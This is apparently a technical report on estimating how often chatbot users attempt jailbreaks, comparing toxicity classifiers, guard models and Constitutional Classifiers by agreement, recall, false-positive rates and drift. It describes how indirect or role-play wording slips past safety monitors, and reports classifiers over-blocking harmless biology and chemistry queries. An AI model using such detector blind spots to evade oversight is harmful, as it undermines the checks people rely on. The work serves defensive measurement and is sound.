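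The method shows people where to look for classifier errors, but it can't measure a classifier's recall. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as ground truth for this comparison, so it would not reveal a conversation that both Claude and the classifiers misjudged. A rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If Claude had scored every conversation one point too high, the correlation would be the same, but the share scoring 3 or more could be far too large.

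The scale measures concern about harm, so an explicit threat would score 5, while a clever attempt to obtain the ginger cake recipe would probably score 1. To use the method for jailbreak attempts, a researcher would have to write a new scale and check it against human labels.

### How a labeler can create a false trend

An imperfect labeler can still show which of two groups has a higher rate of attempts if its error rates are the same in both. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a true difference of two percentage points becomes 1.5 points in flag rates. But if error rates differ between the groups, the flag rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose 2% of both first messages and later messages are attempts, and the labeler's recall is 80%. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent first messages and 4% of innocent later ones, the flag rates will be 2.6%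 and 5.5%.

Yue and Vance found an effect of this kind in 1.25 million comments on news articles. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" as toxic, but 51% of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, the rates were 6% and 10%. Deeper replies address another person more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies in the model's labels. In the human labels, it fell by 0.12 points per level.

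In a sample of the comments, rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment each reply was responding to made the problem worse.

Agreement with human labels did not reveal the bias. On a smaller sample, in which each labeler flagged as many comments as people did, Haiku's ratings matched people's better than the open model Gemma's did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). Yet Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling. Yue and Vance prove that even labels with a kappa of 0.9 could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

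Haiku did not have this bias in the conversations between people and chatbots that Yue and Vance tested. A model that labels jailbreak attempts could have a different bias, such as flagging any message that gives the chatbot a role. It would then report more attempts in groups where role-play is popular, whether or not those users were trying to get around the rules. To detect such a bias, researchers need human labels from each group they compare, since a single error rate for the whole log would hide it.

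## How much the classifiers disagree on the same conversations

Two classifiers can flag similar shares of a log and still disagree on most of the messages that either one flags. *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation endpoint on about 2.6 million user messages to ChatGPT. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of them and OpenAI's endpoint flagged 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73%, which is about 36% of the messages flagged by at least one of them.

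| | OpenAI: flagged | OpenAI: not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify: flagged | 3.73% | 4.39% | 8.12% |
| Detoxify: not flagged | 2.32% | 89.56% | 91.88% |
| Total | 6.05% | 93.95% | 100% |

Only 36% of the messages that either tool flagged received a flag from both. The tools agreed on 93.29% of all messages, but chance alone would produce 86.81%, so kappa (agreement beyond chance) is modest:

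κ = (0.9329 − 0.8681) ÷ (1 − 0.8681) ≈ 0.49

The two tools differ on 6.71% of messages, or about 177,000. If both measure the same thing, one of them must be wrong whenever they differ, so their error rates must add up to at least 6.71%. Detoxify's higher flag rate accounts for less than a third of the disagreement. If Detoxify had flagged every message that OpenAI's endpoint flagged, with both flag rates unchanged, the tools would have differed on only 2.07% of messages, and kappa would have been 0.84.

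Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. If every flag were correct, Detoxify would have missed at least 22% of the toxic messages and OpenAI's endpoint at least 42%.

### Five platforms ranked by two tools

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the same two tools to 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbot services had shared publicly. The table gives the share of user messages each tool flagged and the share of conversations with at least one flagged user message.

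| Platform | Messages, Detoxify | Messages, OpenAI | Conversations, Detoxify | Conversations, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.6% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Grok | 5.2% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemini | 4.3% | 3.8% | 10.1% | 7.9% |
| ChatGPT | 4.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 2.8% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

The ranking of chatbots by toxicity depends on the classifier. Claude's users send the largest share of toxic messages according to Detoxify, but rank fourth according to OpenAI's endpoint. When conversations are counted instead of messages, Grok ranks first with Detoxify, while Gemini ranks first and Grok third with OpenAI's endpoint. Only Perplexity has the same rank in every column, which is last.

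Some of these changes may have other causes. The Claude figures come from only 946 conversations, and the gaps between Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT are often below one percentage point. The two tools also scored different sets of messages, because Yan and colleagues ran Detoxify only on languages it supports, which covered 88% of the messages from Claude conversations but 72% of those from ChatGPT.

The tools disagree about whether users or chatbots produce more toxic text. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages and 1.6% of replies, while OpenAI's endpoint flagged 2.9% and 3.2%. With either tool, on all five platforms, conversations with higher toxicity scores for the user also tended to have higher scores for the chatbot.

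### Guard models and model judges on replies

Newer tools agree somewhat better, but most comparisons test them on chatbot replies. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had three guard models judge replies to 346 harmful questions. The replies came from five chatbots, which had different sets of documents to draw on. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Both agreed less with ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.48.

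Their overall flag rates were similar, which hid large differences between categories.

| Category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |

The three models are not interchangeable, though a researcher who compared only their totals might conclude that they were. ShieldGemma would find almost nothing in a log full of attempted scams.

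Kappa for the same pair of tools also varies between datasets. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, report a kappa of 0.84 between WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, based on 93% raw agreement. The kappa of 0.66 in *RAG-Safety-Bench* corresponds to about 90% raw agreement. It would have been about 0.75 with 93% agreement, so roughly half of the difference between the two kappas arises because flags were rarer in that benchmark.

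*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared WildGuard with GPT-5.2 acting as a judge of whether a jailbreak had succeeded. The judge could label a reply as full or partial compliance. The strict reading counts only full compliance as harmful, while the lenient reading also includes partial compliance.

| Replies | Reading | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,175 from single-turn tests | Strict | 98.3% | 0.65 |
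| 1,175 from single-turn tests | Lenient | 97.3% | 0.56 |
| 290 from multi-turn attacks | Strict | 62.1% | 0.28 |
| 290 from multi-turn attacks | Lenient | 77.9% | 0.53 |

In the single-turn tests, the chatbots refused nearly every request, which made most replies easy to label. The multi-turn sample contained many partial answers, often presented as fiction or role-play. WildGuard flagged 59% of those replies, while the judge found full compliance in only 35%. Given that gap, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.54 even if WildGuard had flagged every reply the judge did. Two human annotators also had difficulty deciding which replies fully complied, and agreed with a kappa of only 0.56.

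### Two tools on users' messages

Classifiers that largely agree on replies may agree less on prompts. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, one of the few comparisons on real users' messages, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 1.5 million English messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M for phrases in eight categories, including insults, threats and attempts to make the chatbot drop its rules. They then compared the matches with the OpenAI moderation labels supplied with the dataset.

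The phrase list flagged 31,755 messages, and OpenAI's harassment and hate categories flagged 16,484. Only 3,240 messages appeared in both groups, for a kappa of 0.12. Counting a flag in any OpenAI category raises the overlap to 12,258 messages and kappa to about 0.26.

Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the gap to messages telling the chatbot to abandon its rules, which often contain no toxic content. The phrase list found 6,403 such messages, 0.43% of the total. A language model checked 74 of them and classified 82% as genuine. OpenAI's endpoint flagged many requests for offensive jokes and stories, most of which the phrase list did not flag.

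Repeated prompts probably increase the disagreement. The 6,403 messages contain only 2,199 distinct texts, because users copy popular jailbreak prompts. If one tool flags a popular prompt and another does not, they disagree every time someone pastes it.

This comparison is closer to jailbreak detection than the others, but only one of the eight phrase categories covers jailbreak wording. Comparisons of two tools that both label jailbreak attempts in the same log are hard to find.

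### Why the tools disagree

Differences in how tools define harmful content can alone produce a large gap in flag rates. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three tools on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between people. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the transcripts, OpenAI's endpoint 2% and ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which covers medical, legal and financial advice. Without that category, its flag rate would have been about 3%, close to the other two. Kim and colleagues also tried giving each tool another tool's definitions, but the results were unreliable.

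Tools may also label different units, such as a prompt alone or a prompt together with its reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), which examines this difference, 53% of 6,000 prompts have a malicious label, but only 8.5% (509) led any of seven chatbots to give an unsafe reply. A perfect prompt classifier and a perfect classifier of whole exchanges would therefore disagree on a large share of cases, mostly harmful requests that the chatbot refused.

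Thresholds also affect how much classifiers disagree. Zhao and colleagues set Detoxify's threshold at 0.1, far below the 0.5 or 0.7 that other researchers have used for toxicity scores. But comparable thresholds do not make tools agree. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of four guard models so that each flagged 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts, then tested them on 647 harmful requests, each worded both bluntly and indirectly.

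| Guard model | Indirect wording | Blunt wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% |

The model that flagged the largest number of indirect requests flagged the smallest number of blunt ones. No single threshold change could remove this kind of difference, because the models respond differently to how a request is worded.

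Training data can affect how much classifiers agree. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, compared four classifiers on chatbot replies to prompts from four benchmarks. Of the 24 kappas between pairs of classifiers, 22 were below 0.20. The highest was 0.38, between two classifiers that detect whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request. The next highest was 0.33, between Perspective API and another toxicity scorer. Gugg and colleagues attribute the higher values to similar training data or design, but the classifiers in each pair also measure similar things.

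Agreement between classifiers is less informative when their training overlaps. Wang and colleagues describe WildGuard as independent of their GPT-5.2 judge because it is built on a Mistral model, but GPT-4 supplied most of WildGuard's training labels.

Some disagreements are simply mistakes. When Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, the annotators changed the label from safe to harmful for 18.7% of jailbreak-style prompts but only 7.0% of plain ones. The original labels, which were largely automated, had probably missed some disguised requests. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in carrying out the task, such as calling a safe reply unsafe because the prompt was harmful, from disagreements caused by ambiguous policies or different values.

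To estimate how much each cause contributes, researchers can have the tools label the same unit of text, compare only the categories they share, and adjust the tools' thresholds until their flag rates match. People can then read the cases on which the tools still disagree. This separates the causes only roughly, because categories with the same name may still cover different content.

### What agreement can establish

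When two classifiers that measure the same thing disagree about a message, at least one of them is wrong, so their combined error rate is at least as high as their disagreement rate. Their error rates could still be high even if they rarely disagree, because both can be wrong about the same messages.

Suppose the bakery's chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are attempts to obtain the ginger cake recipe. Fifty of the attempts include insults and 150 are polite role-plays. Another 100 messages contain insults but are not attempts. Two toxicity scorers that flag every message with an insult and nothing else will agree on all 10,000 messages, for a kappa of 1. But both catch 50 of the 200 jailbreak attempts, a recall of 25%, and two thirds of their flags are wrong.

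Real tools also miss some of the same messages. Karne tested every pairing of the four guard models and three detectors that use a chatbot's internal activations. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two detectors missed the same requests more often than if their misses were independent. Less explicit wording weakened all seven detectors, so adding another of the same kind provided little new information.

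Zeng and colleagues had a person read 29 messages that neither of their tools had flagged. Four of them (13.8%, 95% confidence interval 5.5% to 30.6%) were hostile or manipulative. The sample is tiny and may not be representative. But even at the low end of that interval, about 78,000 unflagged messages would be hostile or manipulative, more than the roughly 74,000 that either tool flagged.

### Flagging on either tool or on both

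A researcher can combine two tools by counting a message as a jailbreak attempt if either flags it, or only if both do. For example, a log of 10,000 messages might contain 200 attempts. Tool A has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 3%, and tool B has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If their errors are independent, the two rules give the following results.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Flag rate |
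|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A alone | 70% | 3% | 4.3% |
| Tool B alone | 60% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Either tool | 88% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| Both tools | 42% | 0.06% | 0.9% |

The true prevalence is 2%. Counting a message when either tool flags it reduces misses but adds false alarms, and requiring both tools to flag it does the opposite. Under either rule, the flag rate is not a reliable estimate of prevalence.

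Assuming that the tools err independently makes combining them look better. If tool B caught only attempts that A also caught, the either-tool rule's recall would stay at A's 70%, but its false-positive rate could be as high as 5%. If the tools' false alarms overlapped as much as possible, requiring both tools to flag a conversation would give a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 0.06%.

WildChat's flag rate is about 10.5% when either tool's flag counts and 3.7% when both tools must agree. Zhao and colleagues recommend using several tools to raise recall. When judging whether seven popular jailbreak prompts had succeeded, they counted a reply as a success if either tool flagged it. The success rates ranged from 16% to 71%, but false alarms from either tool could inflate them.

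Keeping only the messages that both tools flag can discard most of the hostile ones. In Zeng and colleagues' data, 35.0% of the messages that both OpenAI's harassment categories and the phrase list flagged were hostile to the chatbot, compared with 8.1% of those that only OpenAI's categories flagged. The phrase list alone did about as well as both together, at 39.5%, under a somewhat different test. Applying these rates to the number of messages in each group gives about 13,500 hostile messages. Both tools flagged only 1,100 of these, so requiring both flags would lose more than 90% of the hostile messages the tools had found.

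A fair test of combined detectors holds the false-positive rate constant. Karne found that flagging on either of two detectors, each at its own threshold, caught more requests but also raised more false alarms. Under the same 1% false-positive limit as a single detector, no pair did better than the best detector alone.

Majority voting among three tools can make it harder to flag a reply as unsafe on some topics than on others. *RAG-Safety-Bench* counts a reply as unsafe if at least two of its three guard models flag it. Because ShieldGemma flags almost no replies about fraud, such a reply usually needs flags from both other models. All three models flag replies about chemical weapons, so any two can form the majority.

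### Why the overlap cannot reveal what both tools missed

It is tempting to use the overlap between two tools to estimate how many messages both missed. Ecologists do something similar when they count animals by capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second sample. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is

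N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Putting WildChat's percentages into this formula gives an unsound estimate that about 13% of user messages are toxic (8.12 × 6.05 ÷ 3.73 ≈ 13.2). At least one of the tools flagged about 10.5% of messages, so the estimate implies that toxic messages missed by both make up less than 3% of all messages.

The formula assumes that every flag is correct. Zhao and colleagues found that most flags raised by only one tool were correct, but many could still have been wrong. If 40% of these single-tool flags were wrong and all the shared flags were right, the estimate would fall from 13.2% to 8.7%.

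The formula also assumes that the two tools flag toxic messages independently of each other. This is probably false, because blunt messages are easier for both tools to detect. Suppose a log contains 500 blunt and 500 subtle toxic messages, and each tool catches 90% of the blunt ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each tool flags 500 messages, and if their errors are independent within each group, both flag 410 of the same messages. The formula then estimates a total of about 610 toxic messages instead of the true 1,000.

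Messages that neither tool can detect do not affect the estimate. A log could contain another 1,000 or 100,000 polite role-plays designed to extract forbidden content, and if neither tool detected them, n₁, n₂ and m would stay the same. Latent-class models, which estimate error rates from the agreement among several tools, can also give wrong estimates when the tools miss the same kinds of messages.

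Differences in definition raise the estimate instead, because tools that look for different things flag few of the same messages. For Zeng and colleagues' phrase list and OpenAI's harassment categories, the formula gives 31,755 × 16,484 ÷ 3,240, or about 162,000 messages. That is 10.8% of the log, although the two tools together flagged only 3.0%, and only 0.9% remained after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for false flags. The 0.9% excludes messages that both tools missed, but the small overlap can't be used to estimate how many there were, because it mostly reflects the difference between hostility and toxic content.

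## False alarms when attempts are rare

A classifier that seldom flags an innocent message can still be wrong in most of its flags, because innocent messages may outnumber jailbreak attempts by hundreds to one. How often its flags are right depends on the prevalence π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. A log of N messages contains πN attempts, and the classifier flags RπN of them. It also raises F(1 − π)N false alarms on the other messages. Precision is the share of all these flags that are right:

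precision = πR ÷ [πR + (1 − π)F]

This is Bayes' rule, which here gives the probability of an attempt given a flag. N cancels out, so the probability doesn't depend on the size of the log.

When Piet and colleagues tested Meta's attack detector, Prompt Guard, it had a recall of 86.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table applies those two figures to three settings.

| Setting | Prevalence | Precision |
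|---|---|---|
| The benchmark itself, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts | 16.6% | 94.5% |
| A log with ToxicChat's rate of jailbreak prompts | 1.75% | 61% |
| A log with one attempt per 1,000 messages | 0.1% | 8% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row, and only the share of attempts changes. In practice, the false-positive rate would probably change too, because it depends on what the innocent messages are like.

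A million messages at the lowest prevalence would give these counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 869 | 131 | 1,000 |
| Other messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,859 | 989,141 | 1,000,000 |

A reviewer reading one flagged message a minute would need 181 hours to find the 869 attempts. The flag rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true prevalence.

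By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a message is an attempt by R ÷ F, which is about 87 for this detector. At a prevalence of 0.1%, odds of 1 to 999 become about 87 to 999. Most flags are correct only if the prevalence is above about 1.1%.

Catching all 1,000 attempts would raise the detector's precision only from 8.0% to 9.1%. To reach 90% precision at its present recall, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, which means flagging one innocent message in 10,000.

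A rate that low is also hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on n innocent messages, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 innocent messages with no false alarms, and the benchmark has only 19,650.

### The argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes this problem in programs that search a computer system's activity records for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

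Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would account for 20 of them. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% at that false-alarm rate would reduce the share of real alarms only to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall.

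Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms that were usually false. Axelsson acknowledges that the numbers of records and intrusions were assumptions, but the conclusion holds whenever the events of interest are this rare. A chat log with one attempt per 1,000 messages is an easier case because attempts would be 50 times as common as Axelsson's intrusive records.

### A hand check of 1,200 flagged prompts

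Piet and colleagues checked about 19,700 WildChat prompts for their benchmark. They read 1,200 of these because OpenAI's moderation API had flagged Mistral's reply, and only 54 were jailbreaks (4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 5.8%). The other 1,146 flags were false alarms for anyone looking for jailbreaks.

The flags still saved work. The researchers found one jailbreak for every 22 prompts they read, or 4.5%. If the unread prompts contained no other jailbreaks, they would have had to read about 365 prompts at random to find each one. The 4.5% also reflects their focus on reusable exploits, and they might have found more jailbreaks if they had counted every single-purpose role-play.

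Many of the 1,146 flags may have correctly identified harmful content, which is what the API is meant to detect. Piet and colleagues later built a detector that begins with the same check of replies, and they examined its false alarms. Some came from plain harmful requests that Mistral answered without any exploit. In others, the API had flagged a harmless reply, sometimes when the prompt contained words such as "wound" or "abuse".

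### Constitutional Classifiers on live traffic

Developers can run their classifiers on far more real conversations than outside researchers can. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published several results from such conversations for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests and replies about certain weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples for each kind. One classifier screens what the user sends, and another screens the reply as Claude writes it.

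An early prototype, built to be as hard to jailbreak as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot website. Nearly all of those refusals must have been false alarms, because few of the site's users ask about weapons of mass destruction. An improved version with the same targets had a refusal rate of about 1.74%.

Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. For example, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of synthetic jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 randomly chosen live conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's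 summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rise was not statistically significant.

The false alarm rate on one subject can be much higher than the average over all traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones could not interpret the chemistry well enough.

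The refusal rate for real users' chemistry questions fell between the rates for general traffic and the hard test. Sharma and colleagues used a model to select 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of these on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused on general traffic.

### Screening in two stages

The 2026 version of the system, described in *CONSTITUTIONAL CLASSIFIERS++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses two classifiers. The first is a linear probe that reads the activations Claude already produces while writing a reply, so it adds almost no compute. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes more compute. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, with 55% of the weight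 on the probe.

The first stage, a probe, can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it passes exchanges to a second classifier rather than refusing them. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system refused 0.05%. The system needed about one fortieth of the computing power of an earlier one that ran a single large classifier on every exchange.

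A researcher can screen a log in the same way, with two classifiers in sequence. Suppose that a million messages include 1,000 attempts, and that the first classifier, which takes little compute, has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It passes on 950 attempts and 49,950 innocent messages. If the second has a recall of 90% on the attempts it receives, it flags 855 of them. The share of its flags that are real attempts depends on how many of the innocent messages it also flags.

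| | Attempts | Other messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on by the first classifier | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged in the end, if the second wrongly flags 1% | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Flagged in the end, if the second wrongly flags 10% | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |

The higher error rate may be closer to the truth, because the first classifier has already flagged every innocent message that reaches the second. If both rely on the same clues, such as an assigned role at the start of a message, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with their probe's scores than with those of another fine-tuned model. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. They also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests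 than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

In the example, the first classifier misses 50 attempts and the second misses another 95, for an overall recall of 85.5%.

### Why a refusal rate is not a false-positive rate

The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system refused, whether rightly or wrongly. In the notation used above,

refusal rate = πR + (1 − π)F

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that the system refuses, so calculating it requires knowing which messages are innocent. If none of the 500 refusals per million were of real attempts, the false-positive rate would be 0.05%, and if 400 were, it would be 0.01%. The refusal rate therefore sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The refusal rate also gives no information about attempts that the system missed.

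The 0.38-point rise reported in 2025 is even harder to interpret because it counts only conversations that Claude would otherwise have answered. The classifiers may also have flagged conversations that Claude would have refused anyway, some of them harmless, so their false-positive rate could be higher than the rise. Sharma and colleagues sampled the conversations from all traffic, harmless or not, although Anthropic's later summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, describes the rise as an increase in refusals of harmless queries.

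Comparing two refusal rates can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues present 0.05% as a large improvement on 0.38%, but their own version of the older design, with separate classifiers for the user's message and the reply, refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The change of design therefore explains little of the drop. Differences in thresholds, forbidden topics and how refusals were counted may explain more.

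Refusal rates also differ from one log to another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of that older design and a later single-classifier design so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The older system refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the later one refused 0.038%. Both rates concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so neither is an estimate of how many users attempt jailbreaks in general.

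### False alarms from models released in 2026

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities by training other models on its output. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier system, because the new classifiers cover more topics and a session can contain many exchanges.

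The rate also varied greatly with the task. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a news report on independent tests of the model, shows a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark.

False alarms were most deliberate in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that helping someone make a biological weapon would be far worse than frustrating legitimate users. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least about 85% of the original fallbacks were on requests that should have gone through. Anthropic says only that the new version still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use content,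 so the true share could be somewhat lower.

Anthropic's documents differ in how they define "false positive". The August announcement includes harmless requests that fall within a deliberate safety margin around the forbidden topics. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which seems to exclude requests blocked as a precaution. By that definition, Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Neither definition suits a count of jailbreak attempts, because a student's plain question about viruses is a false alarm in such a count whether or not Anthropic intended to block it.

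### What Clio found wrongly flagged

When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, they found four kinds of harmless conversation that the classifiers often flagged:

- requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because these contain personal details and so resemble attempts to track someone
- programming questions, often related to security or networking
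- lists of combat statistics for the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, which are full of weapons and damage
- conversations about choosing profile pictures and headshots

Tamkin and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate for any of these groups, but the list shows that false alarms cluster by subject. Adding a few hundred examples of each group to the training data might remove more false alarms than raising the threshold overall. The clusters also affect comparisons; for example, a flag rate could rise every spring because students are applying for jobs.

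### Thresholds, staged review and repeat users

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to increase precision. At a prevalence of 0.1%, moving the classifier that Piet and colleagues trained themselves from a false-positive rate of 1% to 0.1% would raise its precision from 9% to 49%, but it would miss another 22 of every 1,000 attempts. Most detectors lose more recall than this. The additional missed attempts are likely to be the better-disguised ones, so a strict threshold can change the mix of tactics among the attempts detected as well as their total number.

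As a last stage, people can review a sample of the flags. If a researcher draws 500 at random from the 10,859 flags in the earlier example, about 40 should be real attempts. That gives an estimated precision of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 11%. Reading the sample takes roughly eight hours at a minute per flag, and also shows which subjects cause the false alarms.

Judging users instead of single messages can help because some people try repeatedly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a user who triggers an alarm may still be more likely to be innocent than not, and proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm. Anthropic similarly suggests looking more closely at users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar rule to exclude people who had joined their paid attack-testing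 programme for other purposes, counting queries only from users who had more than 5% of them refused.

Suppose that 10,000 users send 100 messages each, and that 50 of these users make 20 attempts each, so that 0.1% of the million messages are attempts. The detector again has a recall of 86.9% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens when a researcher selects users by their number of flags, assuming the detector's errors are independent.

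| Flags needed | Persistent users selected | Innocent users selected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 50 | 6,308 | 0.8% |
| 3 or more | 50 | 790 | 6% |
| 6 or more | 50 | 5 | 90% |

Selecting only users with at least six flags raises the detector's precision from 8% of flagged messages to about 90% of selected users. But the 90% figure assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which Clio's results suggest is unlikely. Someone who plays Dungeons & Dragons with a chatbot every evening may trigger a false alarm every evening. If 1% of the innocent users write about such a subject and the detector flags a fifth of their messages, almost all of these users will reach six flags, and precision will fall to about 32%. Reading a few flagged messages from each selected user would catch most of these mistakes.

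A rule based on repeated flags can identify persistent users, but it also misses people who try once and give up, so it can't be used to count how many people ever attempted a jailbreak.

The opposite problem occurs when someone spreads activity over many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a group of accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In another case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on one topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts as a group before removing them. A researcher with a public log can look for near-identical prompts across users, but those users may be different people who copied one prompt from a website.

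## How detectors lose accuracy as user tactics change

Error rates measured on one month's messages may not hold a year later. Jailbreak prompts go in and out of fashion, developers train chatbots to resist the popular ones, and people find new uses for chatbots. These changes, which researchers call drift, can make a classifier less accurate even though the classifier stays the same.

### Three kinds of drift

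A classifier's flag rate, πR + (1 − π)F, depends on the prevalence π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. If attempts become more common, π rises while R and F stay the same. If users switch to other exploits or disguises, R usually falls. If ordinary messages change, F changes. The table gives an invented example of each.

| What changes | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Flag rate | Precision |
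|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting year) | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% | 65% |
| Attempts become more common | 3% | 90% | 1% | 3.7% | 74% |
| Attempts become better disguised | 2% | 60% | 1% | 2.2% | 55% |
| Ordinary messages look more suspicious | 2% | 90% | 2% | 3.8% | 48% |
| Attempts become more common and better disguised | 3% | 60% | 1% | 2.8% | 65% |

In the last row, attempts are 50% more common than in the starting year, but falling recall hides the rise. Precision is also unchanged, so researchers would not find the problem by reading a sample of flagged messages. They would have to check unflagged messages too.

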